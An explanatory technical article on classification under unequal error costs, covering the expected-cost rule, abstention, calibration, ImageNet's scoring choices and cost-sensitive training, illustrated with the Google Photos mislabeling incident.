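# Unequal and Unknown Error Costs in Classification, and the Option to Abstain

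## Costs, probabilities and the option not to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "dog" or "bicycle", or a card payment "genuine" or "fraudulent". In 2015 the classifier in Google's new Photos app labeled pictures of two Black people, the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, "Gorillas". Alciné's screenshot also showed airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars labeled correctly, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The insult would have counted as one miss among several hits in the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of inputs it gets right.

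Other mistakes by the same app did much less harm. In May it was tagging dogs as horses, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who answered Alciné, said the app had tagged people of all races as dogs. Accuracy gives all of these errors the same weight. A developer who wants to treat them differently needs separate numbers for how likely each class is and how bad each mistake would be.

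### The expected-cost rule

Most modern classifiers already compute class probabilities before choosing a label. These are estimates of how likely each class is to be the true one for a given input. They add up to 1, and p(j) stands for the probability of class j. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a dog photograph classified as 70 percent Norfolk terrier and 30 percent Norwich terrier. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that a program can safely aim for accuracy alone if it only passes such numbers to another part of a system. A program that posts a label on somebody's account is taking an action, so its design also has to allow for the consequences.

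The consequences go into a cost matrix, a table whose entry C(k, j) is the cost of predicting class k when the true class is j. Correct answers usually cost 0. The costs need not be money: Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also allows wasted time or the severity of an illness. For each prediction k that the classifier might make, the expected cost is the cost averaged over the possible true classes, weighted by their probabilities:

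expected cost of k = Σⱼ C(k, j) p(j)

The rule is to make the prediction for which this sum is smallest.

That prediction need not be the most probable class. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one, because this annoys the customer. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 percent of the amount if it approves a genuine one. If the payment is $1,000 and the chance of fraud is 5 percent, approving loses $31 on average and refusing loses $18, so the bank should refuse the payment even though it is 95 percent likely to be genuine. For a $100 payment with the same chance of fraud, approving loses about $3 on average and refusing still loses $18, so the bank should approve it.

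Now suppose that every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0. Researchers call this 0-1 loss, or uniform costs. The expected cost of predicting class k is then the total probability of the other classes, 1 − p(k), which is lowest for the most probable class. The average cost over many inputs is the error rate, as Turney notes in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*. So a program that always outputs its most probable class is following the expected-cost rule with uniform costs, even if nobody chose them. When there are two classes, the classifier predicts the positive class if its probability is above a decision threshold. Uniform costs put this threshold at 0.5, and unequal costs move it. Russell thinks Google's system almost certainly assigned an equal cost to every error. This is an inference from how such systems usually work, and Russell concedes that exactly how the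 error came about is unclear.

Only relative costs matter for the decision. Elkan notes that multiplying every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every entry, leaves the best prediction unchanged. The entries must share a baseline, though, which is easy to get wrong. In the cost matrix supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1 and refusing one who would have defaulted costs 0. But a refused applicant leaves the bank with the same cash in either case, so Elkan argues that the two entries must be equal. The matrix's creators had counted a missed profit as a cost in one cell but used a different baseline for the others.

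### Abstention as one more action

The actions in the expected-cost sum do not have to be class labels. *Decision theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, has a table with three possible states of a patient (no cancer, lung cancer, breast cancer) and only two actions, surgery and no surgery. Surgery costs 100 if the patient is healthy, 20 for lung cancer and 10 for breast cancer. No surgery costs 0 if the patient is healthy and 50 for either cancer. On those figures, a patient with a 70 percent chance of lung cancer and a 30 percent chance of being healthy should not have surgery, because the expected cost is 44 with surgery and 35 without it.

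Abstention means declining to predict, and is often called a "reject option" or "selective prediction" in the literature. It can enter the cost matrix as an extra row. Turney describes such a row for an "unknown" class, and Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, number it as action n + 1 after the n classes. The abstention cost covers whatever happens in place of an answer. In a medical example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, it is the price of a more expensive test. If a person takes over, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, it is that person's time plus the cost of their mistakes. In a photo app, it may be only that the owner cannot find a picture by searching. The classifier should abstain whenever this cost is lower than the expected cost of every class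 it could name.

A two-class version of the Google Photos case shows how much difference the costs can make. This example, the calculations from it below, and the probabilities in the bank and surgery cases are this reference's own, and none of the numbers come from a real system. A classifier assigns a photograph a probability of 0.97 of showing a gorilla and 0.03 of showing a person. Labeling a person as a gorilla costs 1,000, labeling a gorilla as a person costs 1, and abstaining costs 0.2.

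| Action | Cost if gorilla (0.97) | Cost if person (0.03) | Expected cost | Expected cost if both errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "gorilla" | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Predict "person" | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Abstain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The classifier should abstain. If it had to name a class, it should predict "person", even though it gives that class a probability of only 3 percent, because the expected cost of predicting "gorilla" is about thirty times as high. If both errors cost 1, it would predict "gorilla" at an expected cost of 0.03, and the option to abstain would make no difference. Chow's rule, which assumes uniform error costs and would here abstain only if the top probability were below 0.8, also predicts "gorilla".

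The two labels also require very different amounts of evidence. Answering "person" is the best action once the probability of a person passes 0.8, but answering "gorilla" is best only when that probability drops below 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

One can dispute the 1,000 and the 0.2, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who collaborated with the Photos team, compared the same quantities when she defended Google's choice to withhold the label. She weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a stereotype. The New York Times reported her remarks in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023).

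### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

The decision in the example depends on the classifier's estimate of 0.03, which may be wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a 3 percent chance of showing a person, about 30 of them do.

Small calibration errors can matter a great deal when one cost is large. Suppose the classifier gives person a probability of 0.0001. The expected cost of "gorilla" is then 0.1, less than the 0.2 for abstaining, so the classifier applies the label. If people actually appear in one of every thousand such photographs, the real expected cost is 1, five times that of abstaining. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point has produced the wrong decision. A much larger error can be harmless, because the classifier should abstain whether the true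 chance of a person is 3 percent or 30 percent. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved the general result for choices between two actions. Miscalibration causes a loss only where correcting it would change the decision, and that loss grows with the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes a similar point about weather forecasts, which need good calibration mainly in the range of outcomes where the best action changes.

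An image classifier's calibration depends on the model and on whether its users correct its probabilities afterwards. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a classifier's confidence in its top class and how often that class is correct. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports the ECE of older and newer networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer ConvNeXt was 86.2 percent accurate with an ECE of 0.094, and the older Vision Transformer was 81.8 percent accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks tended to be underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their probabilities implied, whereas earlier studies had mostly found overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's raw scores by a single number, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's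 to 0.021.

An ECE of 0.016 is good by the standards of the field, but it can't settle the gorilla decision. It is an average gap of 1.6 percentage points, while the decision depends on a probability of 0.02 percent. It also covers only the top class. *h-calibration* (2025) describes this "top-label" calibration as a relatively narrow concept, which matters when there are many classes. A classifier might be exactly right that 97 percent of a group of photographs show gorillas and have no reliable idea whether the other 3 percent show chimpanzees or people. If confusing a chimpanzee with a gorilla costs 1, the label "gorilla" has an expected cost of 0.03 if the others are all chimpanzees and 30 if they are all people.

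A low ECE limits how much a decision-maker can lose by taking the probabilities at face value, but this offers only limited reassurance when costs are this lopsided. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the limit is loose and applies to decisions with bounded payoffs. It grows in proportion to the largest cost at stake. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that even the ordinary ECE is hard to estimate from a finite sample. Measuring the relevant frequency directly is slow. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than one in 5,000 photographs in some group are of people, a tester would have to check about 15,000 photographs from that group and find no people.

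Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give the wrong probability for individual inputs, because calibration constrains only averages. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a 3 percent probability of showing a person, which is correct on average. Nine hundred are clear pictures of zoo animals with no chance of showing a person, and a hundred are dim shots where the chance is 30 percent. If the classifier uses only the stated probability, it has to abstain on all 1,000, at a total cost of 200. A classifier that could tell the two groups apart would label the 900 and abstain on the 100, at a cost of 20. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true probabilities within such a group the "grouping loss". They show that recalibration gives the best decisions obtainable from the stated probabilities, and that better decisions require going back to the inputs, for example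 by training the model further.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The expected-cost rule was designed to handle uncertainty about the class, such as when a photograph is dark or two breeds of terrier look alike. The probabilities represent that uncertainty. More training data will not always remove it, because, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, classes can overlap where the input lacks the information needed to separate them. In those cases, it is sensible to abstain or get a better photograph.

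Developers may have no figure for the harm of a mistake even when a classifier is confident of the class. Turney suggests representing this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible costs. Often it will not affect the decision. If the probability of a person is 0.03, abstaining is better than answering "gorilla" for any cost above about 7, so a developer unsure whether the cost is 100 or 100,000 need not find out. At a probability of 0.0001, the break-even cost is 2,000, so the developer does need to know. The difficulty grows with the number of classes. Russell observes that thousands of possible labels mean millions of distinct costs, too many for Google to have specified in advance, and proposes an algorithm that would take its uncertainty about them into account. It might ask its designers whether mistaking a dog for a cat is worse than mistaking a person for an animal,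 and it might well decline to label some images.

The most awkward kind of ignorance is not knowing whether the probabilities can be trusted. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the system's training images included too few photographs of Black people. Their account is compatible with Russell's because the two explain different steps. The shortage of photographs would explain why the classifier's probabilities were wrong, and equal error costs would explain why nothing stopped it from acting on them. Better costs might not have prevented the mistake. If the classifier had given Alciné's photograph a 0.9999 probability of showing a gorilla, the rule with a cost of 1,000 and an option to abstain would still have posted the label.

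This is most likely to happen on inputs unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues treat abstaining on such inputs as a separate type, "novelty rejection", which relies on measuring how far an input lies from the training examples. Recalibration is an unreliable remedy there. When Hekler and colleagues tested networks on artificially corrupted photographs, temperature scaling helped under mild corruption, but under the most severe corruption it left EVA, one of the newer networks, with an ECE 0.034 higher than it had without correction.

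A classifier with a thousand classes can make 999,000 different kinds of mistake, too many for anyone to assign a cost to each. What can its developers do when the costs are unknown? If they let it abstain, does it in practice abstain on the inputs where a mistake would be worst, even though its probabilities may be least reliable on those inputs?

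## Why benchmarks count every mistake the same

ImageNet is the best-known benchmark with a thousand classes, and its organizers did not always count every mistake the same. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, in which research teams labeled photographs they had not seen. Within five years, more than fifty institutions had taken part. The contest had also become the standard test of large-scale image recognition, so its scoring rule mattered to many people who never entered.

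### How ImageNet dropped its second score

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) describes the two scores used in the first contest. The "flat cost" was the same for every mistake. The "hierarchical cost" was based on a tree of classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. It was 0 for the right category and otherwise the height of the lowest node that contains both the predicted class and the true one. Two breeds of dog meet at a low node, so confusing them has a low cost, while a dog and a container ship meet only near the top, so confusing them has a high one.

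In the ImageNet challenge, teams could give up to five guesses for each photograph, and only the best guess counted. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that labeling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so each image had a single official label. A photograph labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and the organizers did not want to penalize an entry for naming it.

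The rules for the second contest, ImageNet (2011), kept both scores and divided the hierarchical one by the greatest possible height. From 2012 the organizers used only the five-guess flat score, so the results page for ImageNet (2012) has one column of errors. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organizers chose the five-guess error because it was the simplest, and because it, the first-guess error and the hierarchical error had all "produced the same ordering of results".

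The 2010 results mostly support this, but two teams change places in the official results published by ImageNet. The University of Tokyo came third on flat cost, and the University of California, Irvine came third on hierarchical cost. Berg and colleagues were therefore more accurate when they said at the time that the two orderings were "almost the same". The table shows five of the eleven teams, each by its entry with the lowest flat cost. The last column is this reference's own calculation of the average distance per missed photograph, which is hierarchical cost divided by flat cost.

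| Team | Flat cost | Hierarchical cost | Distance per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC (winner) | 0.282 | 2.11 | 7.5 |
| XRCE | 0.336 | 2.56 | 7.6 |
| University of Tokyo | 0.446 | 3.65 | 8.2 |
| UC Irvine | 0.466 | 3.63 | 7.8 |
| SRI International (tenth) | 0.751 | 6.67 | 8.9 |

A swap in the middle of the table did not affect who won, so dropping the second score was reasonable for people who wanted to pick a winner and keep the rules simple.

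### Why equal rankings do not mean equal harm

The last column shows why the rankings agreed. The tenth team missed 2.7 times as many photographs as the winner, but its average miss was only 1.2 times as far off, so the number of mistakes determined the order. The order would have been the same even if some mistakes were a thousand times as harmful as others, provided that every team made the harmful ones in about the same proportion. The rankings therefore can't show whether any one team's mistakes are equally bad.

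The second score was also poor at detecting serious harm, because it limited how much any one mistake could count. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) used the same kind of hierarchical cost in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, and in their examples mild errors had costs of 3 to 5 and wild ones had costs of 16 or 17. Suppose, with figures invented for this report, that classifier A makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 photographs, each with a true cost of 1. Classifier B makes 900 mistakes, 899 with a true cost of 1 and one with a true cost of 1,000. B is more accurate but does almost twice as much harm, 1,899 against 1,000. If the worst mistake counted for only 20, B's total would be 919 and it would still rank ahead of A. Both of ImageNet's scores could therefore have wrongly ranked B above A.

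Scoring only the best of five guesses also hides mistakes in the other four. An entry that listed the right label first and an offensive one second got a perfect score for that photograph on either measure. This is harmless in a contest, but a photo app that displayed all five labels would have shown the offensive one to its users.

Even with an equal ranking, developers can gain from using unequal costs. Deng and colleagues, several of whom organized the contest, took four methods of classifying images into more than 10,000 categories and applied the expected-cost rule to their class probabilities, with hierarchical distance as the cost. The average hierarchical cost fell for all four. One method had labeled a photograph of a whipsnake "sundial", and under the new rule it answered "ribbon snake". The researchers point out that training on 0-1 loss does not favor the second answer, because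 that loss counts both answers as equally wrong.

The gains were small, however. The winning team in the 2010 contest entered one version tuned to each score, and by this reference's calculation the version tuned to hierarchical cost improved on the other by less than 0.2 percent. On that evidence, the organizers gave up little by dropping the hierarchical score, though they had not tested a score based on harm.

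### What researchers report now

Accuracy remains the usual measure well beyond ImageNet. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, on machine learning; FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; and CHIL, on health. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to identify from each paper's text whether it involved a classifier, whether that classifier had two classes, and which measures the paper reported. They then used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to review the papers with two-class classifiers, and checked a handful themselves.

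Among the papers with two-class classifiers, 55.8 percent at ICML, 61.3 percent at FAccT and 33.6 percent at CHIL reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8 percent reported a measure called AUC-ROC. A related measure, AUC-PR, appeared in 27.7 percent of the papers at CHIL, 8.7 percent at ICML and 2.9 percent at FAccT. Flores and colleagues found each of the remaining measures in fewer than a quarter of the papers.

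The health researchers' preference for AUC-ROC is not a step toward unequal costs, though it may look like one. AUC-ROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not assume a decision threshold of 0.5, but for a calibrated classifier it amounts to an average over many thresholds, weighted by how often the classifier produces each score. Flores and colleagues object that this makes the relative cost of a missed cancer depend on the distribution of the model's scores rather than on a decision by anyone at the hospital.

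The survey is better evidence about accuracy than about rarer measures. The spot checks found that the model reported accuracy, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR well. But although the first prompt included instructions to look for cost-based measures such as net benefit, its fixed list of names for the model's summary left them out. The survey also covers only two-class problems, where a full cost matrix needs costs for just two kinds of mistake. This makes the result more striking, because the usual excuse that there are too many costs to write down does not apply.

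Other researchers describe the same habit. *No Need for Ad-hoc Substitutes* (2025), a paper on expected cost as a measure of classifiers, says that the general form of expected cost is "rarely used in the machine learning literature". Singh and Khim (2022), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, note that the vast majority of statistical theory on two-class problems concerns accuracy. By contrast, Metrics Reloaded, a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, favors accuracy when classes are balanced and expected cost when some confusions are worse than others, according to the summary in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025).

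### The case for uniform costs

One defence of accuracy is that users weigh errors differently, so any cost matrix published with a benchmark would be wrong for some of them. In prostate cancer screening, an example from Flores and colleagues, a missed cancer may kill the patient, while a false alarm may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients disagree about how to weigh the two. But accuracy also implies a cost matrix, one that treats the two errors as equally bad, which very few patients would accept. People who cannot agree whether one error is 20 or 200 times as bad as another still agree that the two are not equally bad. An evaluator can average over the range of error costs they consider plausible, and Flores and colleagues propose a "bounded-threshold" score that does this.

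Accuracy, like any other fixed cost matrix, gives a single number that anyone can compare. ImageNet's hierarchical cost ranked the 35 submissions of 2010 as easily as its flat cost did. Accuracy also has a long record of past results, which is a good reason to keep publishing it, but a benchmark can publish a second score as well. The choice of score matters because competitors respond to it. At least two teams in 2010 submitted separate entries tuned to flat and to hierarchical cost, and after 2011 there was no prize for hierarchical cost.

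Uniform costs involve a value judgment, although some people prefer them because they seem to require none. Flores and colleagues observe that maximizing accuracy in criminal sentencing means treating a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release. Most legal systems reject that view. When there are many classes, choosing the list of classes is a less visible judgment, because it determines which distinctions uniform costs will weight equally. ImageNet's 2010 list had 68 kinds of tree, and alder and red beech were among the ten hardest categories. Mistaking one for the other counted as a full error. If the organizers had chosen a single class called "tree", the same confusion would not have counted as an error.

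The best argument for counting every mistake the same is that the people who build and test a classifier can leave costs alone if its class probabilities are good, because any user can then apply their own cost matrix. Elkan recommends much the same procedure for the standard learning methods he examined. He suggests training on the data as given, then using the probabilities to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

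This is sound advice about training, but it does not support using accuracy as a test. Accuracy depends only on which class a classifier ranks first, so it does not measure the quality of the probabilities behind that ranking. In the earlier example of a thousand zoo photographs, one classifier gave every picture a 3 percent chance of showing a person, while the other distinguished the clear pictures from the dim ones. Both rank "gorilla" first every time, so both are 97 percent accurate, but with the option to abstain, the first classifier's cost to its user is ten times the second's.

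A test that scores the probabilities, such as log loss, would distinguish the two classifiers. Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so lower is better. By this report's calculation, it is 0.135 for the first classifier and 0.061 for the second.

Flores and colleagues explain how log loss relates to error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs c and a missed positive costs 1 − c, and the user chooses the best decision threshold for each value of c between 0 and 1. Accuracy reflects the average cost at c = 1/2. Log loss adds up the average costs over all values of c, with extra weight near 0 and 1, where one error is far worse than the other. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, weights all values of c equally. Developers already train most classifiers with log loss or something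 close to it, but Flores and colleagues report that developers often return to fixed-threshold measures when choosing which model to use.

An evaluator who accepts the argument from probabilities should publish log loss or the Brier score. The evaluator still needs some information about error costs, because both scores cover every possible cost ratio, including many that no user has. A model can do well on average while its probabilities are poor in the narrow range that matters for one serious mistake.

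### A cost matrix that did not add up

Defenders of uniform costs can also point out that people who write down costs get them wrong. One example is the cost matrix that came with the German credit dataset, part of a collection published in 1994. Elkan criticized the matrix for its inconsistent baseline and gave a simple way to check it.

Suppose the bank has one customer of each of the four types. The middle column below shows the costs in the supplied matrix, and the last column shows the bank's gain or loss.

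| Customer | Cost in the matrix | Change in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 0 | 0 |
| Would repay, refused | 1 | 0 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | −5 |
| Would repay, approved | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | −4 |

Suppose instead that the bank approves four customers who all repay. Its assets rise by 4, so it is 8 better off than in the first case. The supplied matrix gives a total cost of 0, an improvement of only 6, but any consistent accounting method should give 8. The matrix includes the missed profit on the good customer the bank refused as a cost, but omits the profit on the good customer it approved.

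The error does not change which applicants should be refused. By this reference's own calculation, the supplied matrix implies refusing anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default. A consistent matrix, with the approved good customer entered as −1 and both refusals as 0, gives the same threshold. The decision depends only on the difference between the entries for approving and refusing each applicant, and the supplied matrix has those differences right, at 1 for a customer who would repay and 5 for one who would default.

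Adding a third action to the matrix can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the bank can also shelve an application, which costs 0.2 in paperwork and produces no loan. Shelving is never sensible, because refusing also produces no loan and costs the bank no money. But for an applicant with a 10 percent chance of default, the supplied matrix gives an expected cost of 0.5 for approving, 0.9 for refusing and 0.2 for shelving. The bank would therefore shelve the application and lose 0.2, when approving it would earn 0.4 on average. An abstention cost is an extra row of this kind, so a developer who adds one to an existing matrix has to check what the other entries are measured against.

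### Sorting ImageNet's mistakes by severity

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues at Google (2022) examined a large network's ImageNet mistakes one by one. The network, ViT-3B, made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 photographs for which earlier researchers had recorded every acceptable label. A panel of five reviewers decided whether each one was really a mistake and how bad it was.

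The panel set aside 298 of the 676 because the network's answer was acceptable, the official label was faulty or the case was unclear. That left 378 according to the paper's text, or 382 according to its flow diagram. About 41 percent of these were "major", meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. In one, the network labeled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The rest were "minor", such as mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white breed of dog. On a smaller set used to test people, ViT-3B was more accurate than the best human labeler, at 97.8 percent against 97.4 percent, but it still made many mistakes that a person probably would not have made.

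A second network, Greedy Soups, was more accurate and made 249 mistakes, 36 percent of them major. The difference in the share of major mistakes was not statistically significant, and the researchers found no evidence that stronger models fix the worst errors first. As in the 2010 contest, serious and trivial mistakes seem to decline roughly together as classifiers improve. If that held everywhere, accuracy would be a fair guide to which of two models does less harm, but it would still not measure how much harm either does.

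It may not hold everywhere. The panel collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four leading models had made major mistakes, and called the set ImageNet-M. The model that got the most right, 24, had the lowest overall accuracy of the four. This is weak evidence, because the researchers drew the photographs from ViT-3B's errors and used all four models to choose them. They advise against treating the set as another leaderboard and suggest reading the mistakes instead. They note that a model with 40 right answers and only borderline errors could be more useful than one with 55 right answers and 13 absurd ones.

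The panel graded mistakes by how obvious they were, not by how much harm they could do. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle is absurd but hurts nobody, while confusing two similar mushrooms would probably count as minor but could poison someone who trusted the label. The review also shows that a test set gives little information about any particular mistake. Most pairs of confused classes appeared only once or twice in 20,000 photographs, so a developer worried about one harmful confusion could not have estimated its frequency from those photographs.

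More recent work builds severity into the score. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) compares ordinary measures with tree-based ones on models that make different kinds of error. Two of the models made mostly minor errors. Ordinary measures credited them only for their occasional exact hits, whereas a tree-based score placed them clearly above a model that was always badly wrong. For two-class problems, *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that accounts for costs and for limits on how many cases a user can act on. In medicine, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a way to choose classifiers under unequal error costs, and *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) puts a table of clinical severity into the training loss, with the largest penalty for critical missed diagnoses.

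Developers do set explicit weights when there are few kinds of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes classifiers that look for misuse in requests to Google's Gemini models. To set the decision threshold, the researchers gave a weight of 5 to the rate of missed misuse, 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless requests that are hard to tell from misuse, and 50 to the rate of false alarms on plainly harmless ones. They wanted the classifier to almost never block an ordinary user. They also reported results under other weights.

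## Using known costs in training and in decisions

The Gemini researchers used their weights to choose a decision threshold. Developers who know their costs can also use them during training, by making some examples count for more or by changing the loss. With two classes, these methods should in theory lead to the same decisions, but in practice they often do not. Class weights also become less adequate as the number of classes grows.

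### The threshold for two classes

Call the positive class 1 and the negative class 0, and let p be the probability that an input is positive. Predicting "positive" has an expected cost of p C(1,1) + (1 − p) C(1,0), and predicting "negative" has an expected cost of p C(0,1) + (1 − p) C(0,0). Elkan sets the two equal and solves for p, which gives the decision threshold:

p* = (C(1,0) − C(0,0)) / (C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1))

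The numerator is the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct negative. The denominator adds to it the extra cost of a missed positive over a correct positive. If a missed positive costs 99, a false alarm costs 1 and correct answers cost nothing, then p* = 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. A screening program with these costs should follow up anyone with at least a 1 percent chance of having the disease.

The formula assumes that both extra costs are positive. If a false alarm cost less than a correct "negative", while a miss still cost more than a correct "positive", the best policy would be to call every input positive.

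Some learning methods output only a label, and in effect they decide at 0.5. Elkan's rebalancing theorem shows how to move such a method's threshold by changing its training data. To make a learner that decides at p₀ behave as if it decided at p*, multiply the number of negative training examples by

p*/(1 − p*) × (1 − p₀)/p₀

For a learner that decides at 0.5, the second factor is 1. With p* = 0.01, the first factor is 1/99, so a training set of 9,900 negatives and 100 positives would keep all its positives and only 100 of its negatives. An input with a 1 percent chance of being positive has odds of 1 to 99 in the original data and even odds in the reduced data, which puts it exactly on the learner's threshold.

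The developer can delete negatives, give each one a weight of 1/99, or copy each positive 99 times. Under the theorem, these methods are equivalent if they don't alter the mix of examples within the negative class, but their effects differ in a finite dataset. Deletion discards 9,800 examples here, and duplication can cause overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a compromise called Costing. It draws several samples without copying examples, accepting each example with a probability proportional to the cost of misclassifying it, and combines the classifiers trained on those samples.

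### Why Elkan leaves the training data alone

Elkan proves the theorem but advises against using it with the standard methods of the time. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so removing negatives changes little except its estimate of how common they are, and moving the threshold has the same effect more directly. Naive Bayes probabilities are usually too extreme, but they tend to rank inputs in the right order, so Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by experiment instead of calculating it from the formula.

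A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to it. The class proportions have little effect on which tests the tree uses, and Elkan proved that they have no effect under one standard method of choosing tests. They matter much more during pruning, which simplifies the tree. If every class but one is rare, the popular program C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class. Elkan recommends leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probabilities.

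Keeping costs out of training also lets one model serve users with different costs. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which compares ways to handle unequal costs and rare classes, credits this point to Margineantu (2002). In Elkan's card payment example, each payment has its own threshold, and no single rebalanced training set could provide them all.

Early experiments also favored using costs when making the decision. Ting (2000), in *A Comparative Study of Cost-Sensitive Boosting Algorithms*, studied boosting, which combines a series of classifiers, each trained with more weight on examples that earlier ones got wrong. Several versions already included costs in those weights, but applying the expected-cost rule to their output still greatly improved all of them. Ling and Sheng, in *Comparative study of cost-sensitive classifiers*, found that searching for the best threshold, a method they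 had developed themselves, almost always gave the lowest cost among the general-purpose methods they compared.

The main objection to the expected-cost rule is that it needs good probabilities, and Ling and Sheng warn that programs such as C4.5 may not supply them. A threshold search avoids part of this problem because the classifier only has to rank examples well. But the search requires enough labeled examples near the threshold, and with p* = 0.01, few of them may be positive.

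### Three places to put the costs

| Where the costs go | What they can represent | If the costs change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on training examples, by class | One number for each true class | Retrain |
| The training loss | A full cost matrix, if the loss includes one | Retrain |
| The decision rule | A full cost matrix, including abstention | Apply the new matrix |

Weighting is the simplest change to the loss, since it multiplies each example's penalty by a fixed number. Other changes make the penalty depend on which wrong class the model favors, as in the medical loss that uses a table of clinical severity. Class weights cannot represent the cost of abstaining, because no training example has "abstain" as its true class.

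Using costs in both training and the decision threshold can count them twice. Suppose a developer weights positives by 99 during training and then applies a threshold of 0.01 to the resulting scores. If the weighting worked as intended, the effective threshold on the original probabilities is about 0.0001. The developer has to convert the scores back to the original probabilities before applying the 0.01 threshold. For two classes, Elkan's formula for a changed base rate amounts to dividing the odds by 99 in this example, and *Misaligned by Design* derives a version for many classes.

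MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, puts the costs into the training labels. According to Ling and Sheng, it works as follows:

1. It trains many classifiers on random resamples of the training data, a technique called bagging, and combines them to estimate the class probabilities of every training example.
2. It replaces each example's label with the class that has the lowest expected cost.
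3. It trains one ordinary classifier, with no knowledge of the costs, on the relabeled data.

With the costs used above, step 2 would relabel a negative example as positive if its estimated probability of being positive is at least 0.01. The final classifier then learns where the decision with the lowest expected cost changes from one class to another. The method works with any cost matrix and any number of classes. Waikato's *Metacost*, documentation for the machine-learning program Weka, notes that bagging followed by the expected-cost rule should produce similar results. MetaCost has the advantage of producing a single fast classifier, which people can read if it is, for example, a decision tree. But its labels depend on the cost matrix, so new costs require relabeling and retraining.

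### Why one weight per class is not enough

With two classes, one ratio of weights can express the one ratio of costs that matters. Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, show why this breaks down when there are more. For every pair of classes i and j, they require the weights to satisfy

wᵢ / wⱼ = C(j, i) / C(i, j)

Suppose the classes are person, gorilla and statue. Labeling a person as a gorilla costs 1,000, labeling a person as a statue costs 10, and every other mistake costs 1. To match these costs, "person" needs 1,000 times the weight of "gorilla" and 10 times the weight of "statue". But "gorilla" and "statue" need equal weights, so no set of three weights works. With a thousand classes, 1,000 weights would have to satisfy 499,500 such pairs.

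The traditional solution was to weight each class by the total cost of all the ways to misclassify it. In this example, "person" would have 505 times the weight of either other class, which is about half of what the gorilla mistake requires and fifty times what the statue mistake requires.

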